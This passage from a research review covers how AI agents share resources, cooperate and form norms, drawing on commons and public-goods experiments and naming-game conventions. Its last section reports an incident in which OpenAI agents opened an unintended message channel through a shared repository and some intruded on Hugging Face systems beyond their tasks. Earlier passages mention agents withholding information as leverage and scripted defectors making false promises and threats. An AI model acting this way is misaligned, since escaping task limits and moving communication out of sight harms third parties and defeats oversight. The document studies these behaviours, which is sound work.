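| Supply equals demand | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Scarcity | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| Higher scarcity | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

Under higher scarcity, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. The agents that drained it then bore the consequences themselves, making over 93% of their grid purchases in the second half of the run.

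Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that self-interest alone would not have caused this. They calculated what agents would do if each maximised its own supply over time. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, such agents would preserve the reserve in all four conditions. With a factor of 0.90, they would drain it under scarcity, leaving gaps of 0.356 and 0.582, close to those of the real groups. The models therefore behaved like impatient, selfish agents. However, the calculation considered only simple, constant policies. It also treated an outcome as stable if the search found no deviation worth more than 5%, so agents may still have had some incentive to overuse the reserve.

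The first two conditions show that the agents did not drain the reserve regardless of supply. They are weaker evidence against greed, because the rules stopped an agent from requesting more than it still needed after using its battery. If every agent stored its whole surplus and always requested the rest of its need, the reserve would stay about half full or better in those two conditions. Under higher scarcity, the same rule would produce requests averaging 1.11 times peak regrowth over the first 12 rounds (the batteries start partly charged, so the first night's requests are small). Grok's groups also averaged 1.11, while GPT's averaged 1.04 and Gemini's 1.48. Grok's agents, at least, seem to have requested what they needed each night and ignored the falling reserve.

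The researchers call the result a coordination failure, which they define as any avoidable harm from independent choices. That definition also covers an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The label suits this experiment poorly in the narrower sense of agents failing to fit their actions together. At half full, the group needed to save only 1.83 kWh a night under higher scarcity, which it could have done if each agent had switched off less than half a kWh. The agents did not have to work out who should do what, although an agent that cut back alone would mostly have helped the others.

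Self-interest combined with short-sightedness or miscalculation fits the results better. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, as expected if its agents had been misjudging the reserve. The gaps for GPT and Grok did not shrink. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the resource renews and failed coordination could each have produced the same pattern.

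### Agents that cannot divide the work

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a much purer coordination failure, which led to underuse. Each agent had one job to finish on either of two simulated servers. In one test, nine agents remained for the final round. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, and a shared record showed that A was working again after an outage.

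All nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose server A in each of 24 runs. Each time, six jobs finished, three failed, and server B went unused. Selfishness can't explain this, because an agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have served itself better by choosing B, where its job was certain to finish, than A, where it had a 6/9 chance. The agents had the information they needed about capacity, but they had no reason to act differently from identical copies that had read the same text.

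The researchers gave the agents numbers without saying what the numbers were for. In some groups all agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number spread the requests across the servers and increased the number of jobs completed, although the overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed.

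GovSim is weaker evidence of a failure to coordinate than it seems. Piatti and colleagues found more overuse when agents could not discuss their plans, which is consistent with a failure to agree on shares. But discussion also lets one agent correct another's mistakes, as happened in Curvo and colleagues' fishery. Since an equal split of 10 tons each is easy to find, discussion may have helped more by correcting mistakes than by helping agents agree on shares.

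### Selfish instructions, group size and selection

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested selfishness directly by changing the agents' motives. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for several games. Half of the prompts used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" (the Collective attitude), and half used "selfish" or "opportunistic" and similar words (the Selfish attitude). Each model then turned its strategies into code, which could play in groups of up to 256 without further calls to the model.

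In the common-pool game, *n* agents share a stock *S* for 20 rounds. A restrained agent takes *S*/(2*n*) and an intensive one takes *S*/*n*. If *S*′ units remain and the resource can hold *k*, the next stock is

min(*k*, *S*′ + 2*S*′(1 − *S*′/*k*)).

Suppose four agents share a full stock of 16 units. If all show restraint and take 2 each, the remaining 8 units grow back to 16. If one takes 4 while the others take 2, the remaining 6 units grow to only 13.5. If all four take 4, the stock is gone for good.

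Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies managed the stock well in groups of every size. Results worsened as Selfish strategies became the majority, especially in large groups. Both models could evidently write a sustainable strategy, so selfish instructions caused the overuse in their case. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64, even groups made up entirely of Collective strategies scored only 50% on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best. Selfish instructions can't explain that result, so the cause must be the design of the strategies.

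Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their agent, and who tended to copy users whose agents earned more. When agents played in groups of four, 56% of users ended up with a Collective attitude, and the common pool reached 91% on the welfare scale. In groups of 64, these figures were 19% and 15%. A small group sometimes consists entirely of restrained agents by chance, and their high earnings lead other users to copy them. This rarely happens in a group of 64, where selfish agents earn more than the restrained agents around them. The small groups' success also owed much to the choice of model, since 84% of users had settled on Gemini, nearly half of them with Selfish instructions.

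Huynh and colleagues found that population size matters separately from group size. Their groups always had six members. When those six were the whole population, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a mixed population of 30, imitation favoured Gemini's equal split at moderate and high risk. An agent can do better than the other members of its group by contributing less, even if this hurts everyone, but it gains no such advantage over agents in other groups.

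The harm one uncooperative agent does depends on how the others react. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) put one such agent among four in GovSim. Another model planned that agent's behaviour in advance and revised the plan each month. The plans covered six behaviours, including open greed, false promises, threats and panic buying. Averaged across the six behaviours, group survival fell from 12 months to 6.0 with GPT-5-mini, from 12 to 5.2 with GPT-4.1-mini, and from 8 to 2 with Llama-3.3-70B. Groups of Mistral-7B agents lasted one month with or without a defector.

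Games ended fastest when agents were openly greedy or rushed to take resources before others could. Deceptive agents took longer to cause a collapse. Agents assigned to punish did the least damage because they began overharvesting only after someone else had exceeded a limit. In panic buying, an agent takes too much out of fear that others are about to, rather than out of greed.

When one agent is greedy, the others can still save the resource, but only by taking less than an equal share and letting the defector keep its gain. If one agent takes 25 tons a month from a full lake of 100, the other three can preserve the lake by taking 25 tons between them, or about 8.3 each. If they each take an equal share of 12.5 tons, the lake starts the second month with 75 tons and the third with 25, and is empty by the end of that month.

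### Do more capable models cooperate less?

The best-known evidence that reasoning makes agents more selfish comes from Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and decide how many to put into a common project. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally. If all seven share one project, a contributor gets back only 1.6/7, or 0.23, of each token. An agent therefore earns more by keeping its tokens, although everyone gains if all contribute. (Agents could also choose to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments.)

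| Model | Average contribution, of 20 | Share of decisions to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The bottom five rows are reasoning models, and all contributed less on average than the others. In one explanation, o1-mini correctly wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The selfishness account predicts this, because the agent understands the game and free-rides anyway. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also found that reasoning reduced cooperation, and that o1 lowered cooperation in its groups over repeated rounds.

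However, these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The models also differ in their training, and the o3-mini agents contributed more on average as their reasoning effort rose, though the high-effort and o1-preview figures each come from a single run. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also didn't state the agents' goal in the prompt. Huynh and colleagues' later results suggest this can matter a lot, because stating a selfish goal removed nearly all the contributions some models made when the risk was zero. Reasoning models may be more inclined to assume a selfish goal when the prompt doesn't state one.

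In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the conflict of interest. Ten agents hold different pieces of information and need one another's pieces to finish tasks. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps its own copy, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that promptly requests, sends and submits everything completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

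To tell unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers automated each side of the exchange in turn. An agent that does badly when software makes all the requests is failing to share, while one that does badly when software answers all the requests is failing to ask for pieces or submit tasks properly. The first three columns show the tasks completed as a share of the program's total. The last two show the change from the baseline when the prompt spelled out the right steps and when the sender earned a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece it shared.

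| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Replies automated | With explicit steps | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +2.4% | +1.1% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +25.3% | +19.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +99.3% | +74.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | +20.6% | +9.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +82.6% | +190.7% |

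OpenAI's o3 could do the work but withheld information. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39.3% of its written reasoning and none in Gemini-2.5-Pro's. In one case, o3 described some information as "a great bargaining chip". It seems to have treated a purely cooperative task as a negotiation. Withholding gained it nothing, so this isn't selfishness in the usual sense. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but handled its own tasks badly.

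Other models are harder to classify as unwilling or incompetent than these two. In the baseline, o3-mini truthfully answered 94.6% of requests, but it completed far fewer tasks when software made the requests. Automating the requests may have changed its behaviour, perhaps by flooding it with messages. o3-mini and GPT-5-mini both gained more from explicit steps than from the bonus, although Yadav and colleagues class them with o3 as models that fail to cooperate.

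Across all eight models tested, general capability had almost no relationship with performance (a correlation of 0.16). This is evidence against assuming that better models will cooperate, but it doesn't show that they cooperate less. The effect of capability seems to depend on the task. Stronger models survived longer in the original GovSim, which suggests that capability helps when agents must work out a sustainable harvest. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, when agents had equal power, the reasoning model o3 sustained the shared resource in all five runs, while o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, did so in only two. When one agent could move last and take everything that remained, GPT-5's groups collapsed in every run, while the older GPT-4o's survived in every run.

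Greater capability can also make outcomes worse when agents need to make different choices. Mori and Johnson recorded more overload with larger models in limited-access games. In Johnson's later tests, however, the effect of sophistication depended on how scarce capacity was.

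## How do informal norms form and spread among agents?

Agents that share a resource can come to restrain one another without an authority telling them to. In the five-agent fishery, this might start when one agent keeps taking 10 units and some of the others copy it, perhaps because copying is easier than working out their own figure. After enough rounds, each agent expects the others to take 10 and plans accordingly. The habit becomes a norm once the others disapprove of or penalize an agent that takes 20.

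The process can stall at any point. Agents can't copy harvests they can't see, and they won't rely on a pattern that others keep breaking. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that whether people follow a social norm depends on what others who matter to them do or approve of. An agent that follows norms this way may stop limiting its harvest as soon as it believes the others have stopped limiting theirs.

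In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that form shared rules without punishment. The agents inferred rules from the behaviour of experienced agents and maintained them as members joined and left the group. They also converged on shared rules when none existed at the start. But the agents complied with whatever norms they inferred, so the experiment shows how agents learn what a norm requires, but not why a self-interested agent would obey it.

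### Why restraint needs enforcement

A convention needs no enforcement, because an agent that breaks it does worse than one that follows it. Suppose two agents each gain 100 points if they choose the same word and lose 50 if they choose different ones. If a share *p* of an agent's possible partners say M and the rest say Q, the agent expects 150*p* − 50 points from saying M and 100 − 150*p* from saying Q. M is better whenever more than half of the partners say it. Once they all do, an agent that switches to Q loses 50 points instead of gaining 100.

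A norm of restraint is different because an agent can gain by breaking it. In the five-agent fishery, for example, the agent that took 20 units came out 6 ahead. A sanction can remove that gain, but someone has to impose it. Suppose an agent can fine the offender 7 units by giving up 5 of its own, and that the fine prevents a second offence that would have taken 4 units from each of the four restrained agents. The fine saves those four agents 16 units between them, but the agent that imposes it gives up 5 units to save 4. Even if imposing the fine took only 3 units, each of the four would still prefer that another agent did it.

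Economists call it second-order free-riding when an agent benefits from other agents' enforcement without helping to enforce. Agents could punish those that fail to punish, but some agent would have to take on that burden too. Informal rules about how to enforce norms are called metanorms, as *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* explains.

The problem is smaller once a norm is well established, because agents rarely break a norm that everyone enforces. If an agent has to impose the 5-unit fine only once in 100 rounds, enforcement reduces its payoff by an average of 0.05 units per round. A slight tendency to copy others could be enough to keep it punishing despite that loss. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, mentions a similar explanation from research on cultural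 evolution, in which sanctioning spreads locally through conformity. Conformity helps much less at the start, when breaches are common and few agents punish.

### How a pointless taboo helped agents learn a useful one

Reinforcement-learning agents must learn how to punish before punishment can teach other agents anything. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), using groups of eight agents that forage for berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats one, the berries it eats are worth only 1 point. By then it has usually eaten many other berries, so it struggles to learn which one poisoned it.

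The researchers compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that only the other agents can see. Any agent can fire a beam at another, which then loses 35 points. The shooter loses 20 points if the target is unmarked and gains 15 if it is marked, so even a justified punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points.

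Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they soon stopped firing at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only after that ate fewer taboo berries. The penalty for eating a taboo berry came much sooner than the effects of the poison, so it was easier for the agents to connect to the berry.

The taboo on the harmless berry sped up this learning. It led to more violations early on, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. Agents punish in the same way whichever rule was broken, by chasing and hitting the marked agent, but they have to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately. For a time, groups with both taboos collected more reward than groups with only the useful one, even after subtracting the reward lost to the extra punishment. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in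 three, or in two after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The researchers also placed single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with both taboos punished the marked agent sooner and were better at avoiding the poisonous berry. This suggests that the extra taboo changed what individual agents learned, not just how the other agents around them behaved.

Köster and colleagues chose the taboos and marked the offenders, so the experiment does not show a norm arising on its own. They also rewarded agents for punishing, which removed the second-order problem of why an agent would punish rather than leave it to others. Berries were plentiful enough that the agents didn't compete for them, so the taboo protected each agent from its own mistakes rather than a shared stock from overuse.

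### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the content of the norm emerge too. An agent can zap another agent within range or leave it alone. The system records a zap as disapproval and the absence of one as approval, and every agent can see the whole record. Each agent trains a neural network classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees.

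The agent then gets a small extra reward for zapping where its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping elsewhere. Apart from this, it pursues its own reward. The agents don't need to see one another's rewards, unlike those in Hughes and colleagues' work on envy and guilt.

In one of the two test games, agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and half get twice as much from green. The group does best if it settles on one colour, but each agent has an incentive to eat rather than plant. In the other game, agents clean up two types of pollution, and apples grow only if the agents concentrate on one type.

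Groups with the classifier were better than ordinary learners at settling on a single colour or type of pollution, and they earned more even after subtracting the reward they lost by being punished. They zapped each other about as often as ordinary learners did in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from whom they zapped. In the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues measured how much more likely agents were to be zapped if they free-rode or planted a rival colour, and concluded that this pressure helped keep a group on its chosen colour.

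The researchers call this a bandwagon effect. Early on, agents punish each other by zapping almost at random, but the classifiers pick up weak patterns in the zapping, and the agents then reinforce those patterns. Some groups settled on planting blue even though it was no agent's first choice. This norm takes hold if agents happen to plant blue early and punish those that don't.

A successful norm may also remove the examples that agents learn it from. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers learn throughout training, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell, possibly because agents stopped misbehaving and the classifiers, which received no more examples of punished behaviour, could no longer identify what to punish. The researchers therefore froze the classifiers partway through training. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves still did better than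 ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with a public record.

The built-in reward for punishing in line with the group also solves, by design, the second-order problem of why any agent would bother to punish. The experiment shows that agents with this motive can work out a norm for themselves, but it doesn't show how they would acquire the motive. Punishment may also work partly because offenders learn from it what the group expects. *Punish and Voice* reports a public-good experiment with people in which punishment raised cooperation more when it came with a message about the norm.

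### Conventions among language-model agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied conventions with a naming game. In each game, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games, but its instructions mention only one other player, not the wider population. Agents earn points only for matching their current partner, so nothing directly rewards agreement across the population.

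All 24 agents nevertheless came to use the same letter, by round 15 with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later with the older Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

Some letters became the group's convention much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias and traced its origin in a version with two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By its third game, it chose M 56.3% of the time. After failing with M and then Q, an agent chose M next in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q in only 45%. Individual agents are therefore biased, but only in how they respond to certain histories, so the bias can't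 be detected by testing their first move.

### How a minority overturns a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly an established convention holds by adding committed agents that always used the other letter. A simple model shows how such a minority can overturn the convention. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever letter it met most often in its last five games, and a quarter of the population is committed to the new letter. By chance, about 10% of ordinary agents will have met at least three committed partners. When they switch, the new letter's share rises to about 33%. Now about 20% of ordinary agents meet it most often, its share rises to 40%, and the process continues until everyone uses it. With a committed minority of 15%, the new letter stalls at a share of about 20%.

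Earlier experiments with people found that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2 (16 in 24), partly because the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory and played in a larger population. The favoured letter was harder to dislodge than the other. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents, so a convention among such agents doesn't always sustain itself.

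Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found that who meets whom also matters. They simulated up to 100,000 agents using the probabilities with which four models respond to each possible history. In a network where a few agents (hubs) have many links, the median critical minority was 3% if the committed agents were hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had few links. An average hub plays about 12.7 games per round, compared with one for an agent with few links.

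The network can also change which convention wins. When any agent could meet any other, populations of GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" nearly always settled on "she". In a network of 100,000 agents with four links each, they settled on "he" in every run. But in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won in every network.

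These experiments test only coordination, because an agent in the naming game never gains by breaking the convention. They can't show whether language-model agents would sustain a norm of restraint in using a shared resource.

### Cooperation passed down over generations

The Donor Game gives agents a reason to defect, because an agent that donates loses some of its own resources, although the recipient gains more than the donor gives up. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language-model agents play it over several generations. The agents that earned the most in each generation survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

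Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could pay to punish others, only the Claude groups earned more. Results also varied between runs of the same model, which suggests that chance events early on shaped what later generations inherited. However, selection by earnings does not always favour cooperation, as Willis and colleagues found with large groups.

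### Harvesting, punishing and voting on a norm

Gupta and colleagues combined punishment, learning from others and an explicit group norm in a simulated fishery. Ten agents share a lake that holds up to 300 fish. They are told only that each villager needs a fixed number of fish a day and dies if its payoff becomes negative, not how the fish population grows or how payoffs are calculated.

Each round, an agent chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches α*eR* fish, where *R* is the stock and α is the efficiency of fishing. It sees the other agents' efforts and what they have earned, and may name one to punish. It then revises its own strategy and proposes a policy for the community. The agents vote, and the software gives everyone the text of the winning policy for the next round.

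The fish regrow fastest when the lake is half full, following the same kind of rule as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' energy reserve. At that level, the lake gains 15 fish a round in the scarce setting (growth rate 0.2) and 45 in the rich setting (growth rate 0.6).

Before using language models, the researchers tested programmed agents that copied the successful. Agent *i* adopts the strategy of a randomly chosen agent *k* with probability

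1 / (1 + exp(−δ(*P*ₖ − *P*ᵢ))),

where *P* is an agent's recent payoff and δ here sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. With δ = 0.1, an agent copies a peer that is 20 units ahead 88% of the time and an equally successful one half the time. When the researchers switched off punishment at round 15, these groups depleted the lake sooner. Altruistic groups lasted longest when fish were scarce, and mixed groups lasted longest when fish were plentiful.

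The language-model agents read about their peers' results and decided for themselves what to change, rather than copying strategies directly. Each agent began with an altruistic strategy, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as maximising its catch. Groups were all altruistic, all selfish or evenly split. A run lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if the stock collapsed or any agent starved. Each condition had ten runs.

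| Model | Scarce setting | Rich setting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lasted longer from altruistic starts | Often reached 50 rounds, especially from selfish starts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Lasted longer from altruistic starts | About 30 rounds from any start |
| GPT-4o | Lasted longer from altruistic starts | About 30 rounds from any start |
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B | Collapsed early from any start | Often lasted longer from selfish starts; altruistic groups sometimes starved |

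In the rich setting, model choice accounted for 28% of the variation in survival and starting attitude for only 2%. DeepSeek-R1 groups lasted significantly longer than all the others. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups settled at a lower harvest, so some of their runs may have ended because an agent starved rather than because the lake was depleted. In the scarce setting, models differed much less.

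The policies agents proposed show how a norm can follow experience. In examples from the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents both began by recommending full effort. DeepSeek-R1 lowered its proposal to 0.6 by round 10, and by round 50 it called for a strict range of 0.6 to 0.65, with penalties and support for poorer villagers. GPT-4o lowered its proposal to 0.9, then 0.8, and reached 0.6 only in round 30. GPT-4o adjusted slowly in these examples, although Gupta and colleagues write that it hardly changed its targets.

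They then tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B without the information about peers, without the vote, or without both. The table gives average survival across all settings and starts. The figure for the full version is calculated from the published averages, assuming each average covers the same number of runs.

| Version | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Peer information and vote | 23.0 |
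| Peer information only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Learning from successful peers did little by itself, and adding it to the vote seems to have worsened results on average. An agent that overharvests looks successful until the stock runs down, so its peers may learn to overharvest too. The vote helped more, although GPT-4o groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with the vote alone, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. A policy that agents vote for and the software then announces is closer to legislation than to an informal norm.

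The study offers less evidence about punishment. Gupta and colleagues describe punishment as costly to the punisher, but their listed parameters set that cost to zero, which would remove the second-order problem. They also tested the effect of removing punishment on the programmed agents only. Even for those agents, the comparison of attitudes is hard to interpret, because they write that altruists punish more, but the listed parameters make altruists punish much less.

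### Do models form norms or repeat them?

Language models' training data includes a great deal of writing about human norms and experiments on how they form. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents in the naming game may just be reproducing what that data contains about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most models' answers identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge.

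In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models predicted convergence between two players, not across a population. When asked, every model tested said it faced a single opponent. If each agent stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. A script that ends in agreement also doesn't explain why a committed minority can overturn that agreement.

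The agents' behaviour supports this reply. Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. If they always did so, an agent playing Q and one playing M would swap letters when they met, and the number of agents using each letter would never change. Agreement therefore depended on how the agents responded to longer, mixed histories, which they could hardly have learned from a remembered description of the game.

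A weaker version of the objection still holds. Passaro and colleagues needed only a fixed table of each model's responses to simulate whole populations. Training produced those responses, which, together with who met whom, determined the population's convention. The convention can be new to the group even if no agent has learned a new kind of behaviour. In Gupta and colleagues' fishery, human norms influence the outcome more directly, because some agents start with an instruction to preserve the lake. Reinforcement-learning agents begin with no knowledge of human norms, so they avoid this problem, but their designers had to give them a reason to punish.

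An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving groups of copies of one model different arbitrary rules to discover. In each group, a few scripted agents would follow a randomly chosen rule, such as harvesting only in rounds when the stock is an even number, and would penalise agents that break it. The researchers would then replace the scripted agents with newcomers. If each group kept its own rule and its members accepted a loss to enforce it, the norm must have come from the group's history. If all the groups drifted towards equal shares, the model's existing preferences would explain the result better. The researchers should also show a fresh copy only the instructions and ask it to predict each group's rule. If the rule came from the group, the copy should do no better than chance.

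Such a test would not show whether the models had learned the general practice of following and enforcing rules from human writing. Barrie and Törnberg consider this problem intractable without strict control over the training data. Evidence from outside the laboratory doesn't solve it either. Passaro and colleagues recount that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI coordinated joint projects that no experimenter had planned, but these agents also ran on models trained on human text.

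## What did agents do when they found one another through shared infrastructure?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a software repository they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents went beyond what their tasks allowed and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

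*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how these agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over six days at OpenAI, they studied a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

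### How the agents met

The agents installed software from Artifactory, a repository program that did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents that got stuck on their tasks often searched the repository for anything useful, and could see there what other agents had been fetching.

Agents had already met this way during training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the repository asking for it. Other agents started finding such notes the next day, and the notes gradually became a message board. OpenAI rebuilt the repository in early July after an outage, which also erased the board.

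ExploitGym resumed on 7 July. The next day, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, concluded that the intended solution could not work. It had noticed that other agents were using the repository, and at about 23:00 UTC it posted a message that named its task, described the obstacle and asked for ideas. Others soon found the message and worked out how to post their own. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. PHASEONE10841 did not realise that it had inspired them, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. This was partly true, because other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier.

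Many more agents joined the board after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, so its later growth was due as much to OpenAI's schedule as to word of mouth. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by their opening words. About 37,400 shared information or ideas (a category that includes replies), 19,300 asked questions or made requests, and 6,700 reported results. Only about 3,800 dealt directly with coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait.

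### Handover and division of labour

Each agent had a budget that limited how much work it could do before its run ended. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The agents arranged this handover themselves, whereas in the Donor Game the experimenters passed the survivors' strategies on to each new generation.

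The successor became the board's main coordinator. It reasoned that agents were duplicating too much work and that it should delegate instead of owning everything. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

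Some agents took responsibility for a project, moving it forward and reporting on it. Others were recruiters, long-running agents that looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might end their runs. Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams.

Much of the work needed no assignment, however. Agents' machines occasionally reset without warning, and the successor assigned an agent to find out why. That agent made little progress, but another later took up the problem and built a working system that logged each reset for everyone. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the intrusion during the busiest hour for joining, and found that only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. The board had coordinators, but most agents seem to have chosen their own work from what others had posted.

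### Names and mailboxes

The agents named themselves, usually after their tasks, and those with the same task added a letter, as in 23619B and 23619E. They developed a standard message format that gave the message type, the sender and where to send a reply. A strict search found 24,778 messages marked as to or from a particular agent, but it probably missed many others.

Every message also began with "zz". The agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so this prefix put messages ahead of ordinary entries. The founder may have got the idea from an unrelated entry that also started with "zz". Like the letters in the naming game, the prefix was a pure convention, since an agent that broke it would only have made its own messages harder to find.

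Mailboxes spread more slowly. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder where others could leave messages for it, because the main list had become too long. Nobody ever used it. About five hours later, 23619E had the same idea, apparently independently, and announced its own inbox. It then tried to write to 23619B's inbox, found none, and posted on the main board as usual. 23619B left a message in 23619E's inbox about five hours after that.

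Several hours later, another agent looked at a third agent's inbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and within minutes set up its own, which eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted about 19,500 messages in mailboxes. The failed first attempt shows that a useful convention can be slow to start, since an inbox doesn't help until other agents know to look for it.

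### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Agents that shared files and tools needed ways to avoid undoing one another's work. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone for now, and VETO to reject a proposal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a coordinator that asked the other agents to hold while it prepared its next step. The others reasoned that they should respect this and wait for it to post GO. In another case, an agent wanted to email a stranger who owned a dataset, and asked the others to consent or veto. One vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it.

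These were norms in the sense of the previous section, since agents expected one another to follow them and objected when someone didn't. Wijk and colleagues' examples include frustrated complaints about broken holds but no penalties.

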